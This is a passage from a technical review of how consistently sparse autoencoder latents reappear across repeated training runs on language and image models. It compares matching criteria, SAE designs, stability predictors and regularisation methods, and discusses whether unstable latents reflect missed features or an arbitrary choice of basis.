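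Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, use a stricter rule. They match the encoder directions and the decoder directions separately, and call a latent shared only if both matchings give it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, applied both rules to the same SAEs, trained on images of handwritten digits. They found that 48% of latents had a match by decoder direction alone, but fewer than 2% were shared under the stricter rule.

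With more than two runs, researchers can estimate each latent's reappearance probability as the share of the other runs that contain a match. A few runs give only a rough estimate. For example, a latent that returns in half of all runs will match in both of two repeats a quarter of the time.

### How many latents return

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M, using 8 billion tokens in the same order. The two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. For an SAE with about 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B, 30% of the latents were shared.

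They then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia layer. On average, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight runs. If every latent independently had the same 42% chance of returning in each run, only about 1% would have gone unmatched. Some latents must therefore return almost every time and others hardly ever.

Overlap between runs fell as the dictionary grew and as k increased, and it rose with longer training. On GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more latents between runs than TopK SAEs did. The effects of dictionary size and the L1 penalty help explain why earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller SAEs with an L1 penalty, found more than 90% of latents in both runs.

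Unmatched latents can have clear meanings. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its written description predicted its activity with a score of 0.87. Its assigned partner in the other run responded to fragments of words, and the cosine similarity between the two was about 0.1. Shared latents had higher scores on average. Paulo and Belrose selected such examples for their good descriptions, but the examples show that a single run can miss latents that people would find meaningful.

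### What distinguishes the latents that return

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64. On average, a latent had about a 0.75 probability of reappearing in another run. They classed 52% of latents as stable, meaning they returned in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% as unstable, meaning they returned in at most 5%.

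The average of 0.75 is compatible with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, used many-to-one matching, and trained a smaller dictionary on a different model. The type of matching probably matters least, since one-to-one matching gave them nearly the same set of matched latents.

To find out how much unstable latents matter, the researchers set random selections of latents to zero. Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so they removed four unstable latents for every stable one, which more than made up for the difference. Removing unstable latents barely changed the explained variance and only modestly worsened GPT-2's predictions, while removing far fewer stable latents did much more damage. Training to minimise squared error only weakly constrains directions that contribute so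 little to the reconstruction, which may be why they vary between runs.

Stable and unstable latents also respond to different things. Gerasimov and colleagues compared automatically generated descriptions of the latents, using only descriptions that predicted activity well. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of the descriptions of stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. A typical unstable latent responds to words beginning with "wr", and a typical stable one responds to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 correctly classified 88 of 100 latents as stable or unstable.

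One control used SAEs trained on a GPT-2 model with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply, but automatic descriptions could still score highly. Checking whether latents reappear when training is repeated therefore detects a failure that description scores can miss.

### Sparsity and the type of SAE

Gerasimov and colleagues also compared several SAE designs on the same layer, all with 16,384 latents:

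| Design | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| Standard, with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of k. For TopK, a larger k improves reconstruction but makes the latents less stable. The standard L1 SAE is the most stable but has the worst reconstruction. Its stability advantage may not be general. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out in *Ablating Archetypes* that Song and colleagues (2025) found TopK SAEs more consistent than standard ones. Differences in the number of dead latents may explain part of the conflict.

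Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found a much sharper effect of k. They trained three TopK SAEs, each with 8,192 latents, at each of three values of k on a 512-neuron layer of Pythia-70m. A latent counted as stable if it had a match in both other runs. The last column is derived from their figures, and a latent is live there if it was active at least 100 times in 1.31 million tokens.

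| k | Stable latents | Latents that were never active | Share of tokens on which an average live latent is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 128 | 56% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| 256 | 3% | 69% | 15% |

Dead latents account for part of the collapse at k = 256, because a latent that never becomes active gets little or no training and would not be expected to match anything. But only about 16% of the live latents were stable at this setting. Adjusting the matching threshold to each SAE's own similarities did not close the gap either.

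The more likely explanation is that k = 256 is half the number of neurons. Many different dictionaries can reconstruct 512 values well by combining 256 directions, so the training objective does little to favour any one of them. At this k, the average live latent is active on about one token in seven, which is hardly sparse. The 3% figure comes from a setting with almost no sparsity constraint, so extrapolating from it to the usual range of k would be a mistake.

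Lim and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Paulo and Belrose all presented the activations in the same order in every run. Lim and colleagues suspect that this makes the dictionaries easier to match. An independent group repeating the work would probably use a different order and might use different text, so the published figures may be too high for independent replications.

### Predicting stability from one run

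Training several large SAEs is expensive, so Lim and colleagues tried to use measurements on a single SAE to predict which latents would reappear in other runs. They fitted an L2-penalised logistic regression to six statistics for each latent, including its activation frequency, its average strength when active, and how much the reconstruction worsens without it. At k = 64, the regression separated stable from unstable latents with an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for frequency alone. They left out latents that matched in only one of the two other runs, which made the task easier.

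The best single predictor of whether a latent returned was neighbour crowding (AUC 0.82), the average cosine between a latent's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Latents in crowded regions returned more often. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought every run would have to learn an isolated direction, whereas directions in a crowded region could rotate between runs.

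A latent in a crowded region might pass the threshold only because the other dictionary has many directions nearby. The paper tested this by comparing when matched latents were active. The median correlation between a stable latent's activity and its match's was 0.90, while the second-best match had a correlation of at most 0.03. Agreement was highest in the most crowded regions, so accidental matches do not explain the result.

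A regression fitted on Pythia-70m worked almost as well on two larger Pythia models as regressions fitted to those models directly. On GPT-2, its AUC was 0.77 after rescaling the statistics to that model's range, but 0.41 without rescaling, worse than guessing. A regression fitted early in training also transferred poorly to the finished SAE. Obtaining the initial labels still requires training several SAEs.

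### Attempts to raise stability

Jedryszek and Crook added an L2 penalty on the SAE's encoder and decoder weights. Because they also fixed every decoder direction at length one, the penalty could only shrink the encoder. For TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, the penalty raised the share of live latents that were strictly shared from under 2% to about 35%.

The penalty also eliminated about 90% of the latents. At k = 40, the number alive fell from 16,384 to 1,699. The number of shared latents therefore rose from at most about 330 to about 600, a much smaller gain than in percentage terms. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from a smaller effective dictionary, and Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between smaller SAEs. Training an unpenalised SAE with about 1,700 latents would test this, but Jedryszek and Crook left that to future work.

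They also tested steering by adding a latent's direction to the activations while the model wrote and checking whether the text moved towards the latent's concept. The success rate was 6.3% without the penalty and 13.0% with it. These rates cover only latents with a valid description, which included all 300 sampled without the penalty but only 185 of the 300 sampled with it. If the other 115 count as failures, the rate with the penalty drops to 8.0%, and the difference could easily be chance.

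Fewer than 10% of the latents in the unpenalised SAEs had a decoder match, whereas Lim and colleagues found that 64% of latents were stable at k = 64 in the same layer of the same model. The matching rule cannot explain a gap this large, since both figures are based on decoder directions. Differences in dictionary size and training probably contributed.

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) restricts every decoder direction to a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that sum to one. In practice, the averages use k-means cluster centres of the data. A relaxed version allows small departures, which restores most of the lost reconstruction quality. For ordinary TopK SAEs on DINOv2, an image model, matched latents from separate training runs had an average cosine of about 0.5. Fel and colleagues suggest that about half of the concepts return and the rest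 are new, although the same average could arise if every latent returned with a cosine of 0.5. They report that their method is much more stable than ordinary TopK SAEs.

Brzozowski and Chung attribute this result to the starting dictionary. With the same data and settings, k-means gives the same cluster centres every time, and each run starts with these centres as its dictionary. The dictionaries are therefore identical before training, and in their replication they stayed identical. Fixing the random seed would make any SAE repeatable in the same sense. Convergence between runs with different starting dictionaries, which Brzozowski and Chung call stabilisation, would be stronger evidence.

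They tested this on a layer of Pythia-160m with random starting dictionaries. After 50 million tokens, the average distance from a latent to its nearest counterpart, measured as one minus the cosine, was about 0.17 for ordinary TopK and 0.35 for the archetypal version. The constraint slowed convergence. The training run was short and used a language model, whereas the original results were for image models, but it shows that a shared starting dictionary can produce the reported stability without the constraint.

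Brzozowski and Chung also found a problem with the measurement. Activations often have a large mean, which every cluster centre includes, so the centres point in similar directions even if they represent different things. In the Pythia layer, the average cosine between different centres was 0.36, and it fell to zero when they subtracted the mean activation. Without this correction, a method that keeps its directions near the mean looks more stable than it is.

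**More data.** Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Most benchmark scores came close to those of the reference early or showed no steady trend. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the share of the model's predictive ability that survives reconstruction was only 0.007 below the reference with 5 million activations and 0.002 below with 50 million. The latents themselves took much longer to settle:

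| Activations | BatchTopK: encoder and decoder agree on the partner | BatchTopK: strictly shared | Standard SAE: strictly shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 47% |

A researcher who stopped training when the benchmark scores levelled off would therefore have a dictionary that was still changing substantially. However, the experiment compares amounts of data, not seeds. Without a second reference run on 500 million activations, the highest achievable overlap is unknown. The runs may also have had the same starting weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the matched latents have the same index in both SAEs, which is very unlikely by chance among thousands of latents. If the runs did share starting weights, that may account for part of the agreement in the second column.

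They also prove that SAEs trained on a sample and on the full data converge to the same dictionary as the amount of data grows, but only if training comes close to the best solution and all the best solutions contain the same directions. If several dictionaries are equally good, more data does not determine which one training finds.

Gerasimov and colleagues combined the decoder directions from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 most likely to reappear. They initialised a new SAE with these directions and trained it on about 2 million tokens. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. Its average description score rose from 0.82 to 0.85. Three other benchmark scores changed by less than 0.02, which is too little to interpret because such scores vary between seeds.

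The method's main drawback is that it requires training several SAEs first. It also selects directions because they recur, so their high reappearance afterwards is partly a result of that selection. During the final training, some latents moved towards directions with lower reappearance probabilities, which suggests that less stable directions help with reconstruction.

### Missed features or a free choice of basis

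Learned dictionaries may differ between training runs because the network has definite features that some runs fail to find. They may also differ because parts of the activation space have no preferred directions, so each run learns its own axes (a basis) for the same subspace.

Suppose part of the activation space has three dimensions. One run learns six latents, along the positive and negative directions of three perpendicular axes. Another run learns the latents (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and their opposites, which also lie along three perpendicular axes. The best match for every latent has a cosine of 2/3, so none passes the 0.7 threshold, yet both dictionaries can reconstruct every activation in this space exactly.

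Whether the difference between the dictionaries matters depends on how the activations are distributed inside the subspace. If they are spread evenly in all directions, the dictionaries also do equally well at any level of sparsity, and the choice between them is arbitrary. But if each activation lies along one of the first run's axes, the first dictionary needs one active latent to represent it and the second needs three, so the second run has not recovered the features.

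Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that unstable latents from different runs share a subspace. In GPT-2's 768-dimensional activation space, the unstable latents had an effective rank of about 500, compared with 620 for an equal number of stable ones. (Effective rank measures how many dimensions a set of directions fills, allowing for some being filled more than others.) The main directions of one run's unstable latents also captured those of other runs nearly as well as their own. But 500 effective dimensions is a very large part of a 768-dimensional space, so two runs could share that subspace and have little else in common.

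Gerasimov and colleagues also built a synthetic model with 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. Latents for the 20 returned only about a quarter of the time, although the plane was partly reproducible. Crowding features into a small subspace is therefore enough to cause instability, even when there are correct directions to find. The 20 features were real but the SAEs missed them, and the researchers could recover some of them by analysing the reconstruction errors. A reproducible subspace is therefore compatible with either a free choice of directions or real features that the SAEs missed.

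On GPT-2, the share of unstable latents fell as training increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, which suggests that some instability comes from incomplete training. The share then levelled off at about 8%, which could mean either that some choices are arbitrary or that training regularly settles on inferior solutions. The standard SAE had almost no unstable latents on the same activations, so the training objective must be partly responsible. However, an L1 penalty may make every run choose the same axes, so this stability does not prove that the standard SAE found the right features.

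If the choice of axes is free, a claim about a single latent is partly a claim about the random seed, so it is safer to describe the subspace. Some conclusions may not depend on individual latents. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve physics equations, reports that its measure of causal localisation was stable even though the dictionary directions were not. But that comparison changed the seed of the network being studied, so it does not directly test whether the conclusion survives retraining the SAE.

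### Why a stable latent can still be wrong

The SAE that copies each neuron's positive and negative parts would reappear exactly in every run, even though some of the neurons it copies are polysemantic. Training with a very low L0 can also favour latents that mix features, and every run may then find the same mixtures, as in the earlier example with two features and one active latent. TopK latents become more stable as k falls, so choosing k by stability would lead a researcher towards the low values of k where this mixing is worst.

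Latents with matching decoder directions may still behave differently. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the directions can be fairly stable across runs while the latents' values on the same inputs are not, so two runs may represent an input differently. Lim and colleagues found good agreement on when matched latents were active, but point out that this does not establish that the latents have the same causal role.

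*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes reporting how many matched pairs pass a test based on the network's output, alongside how many have a high cosine similarity. In DINOv2, a larger share of pairs passed in layer 11 than in layer 6. If a pair passes, a researcher can expect an edit to have a similar effect with either SAE. A pair can also pass if both latents mix the same two features.
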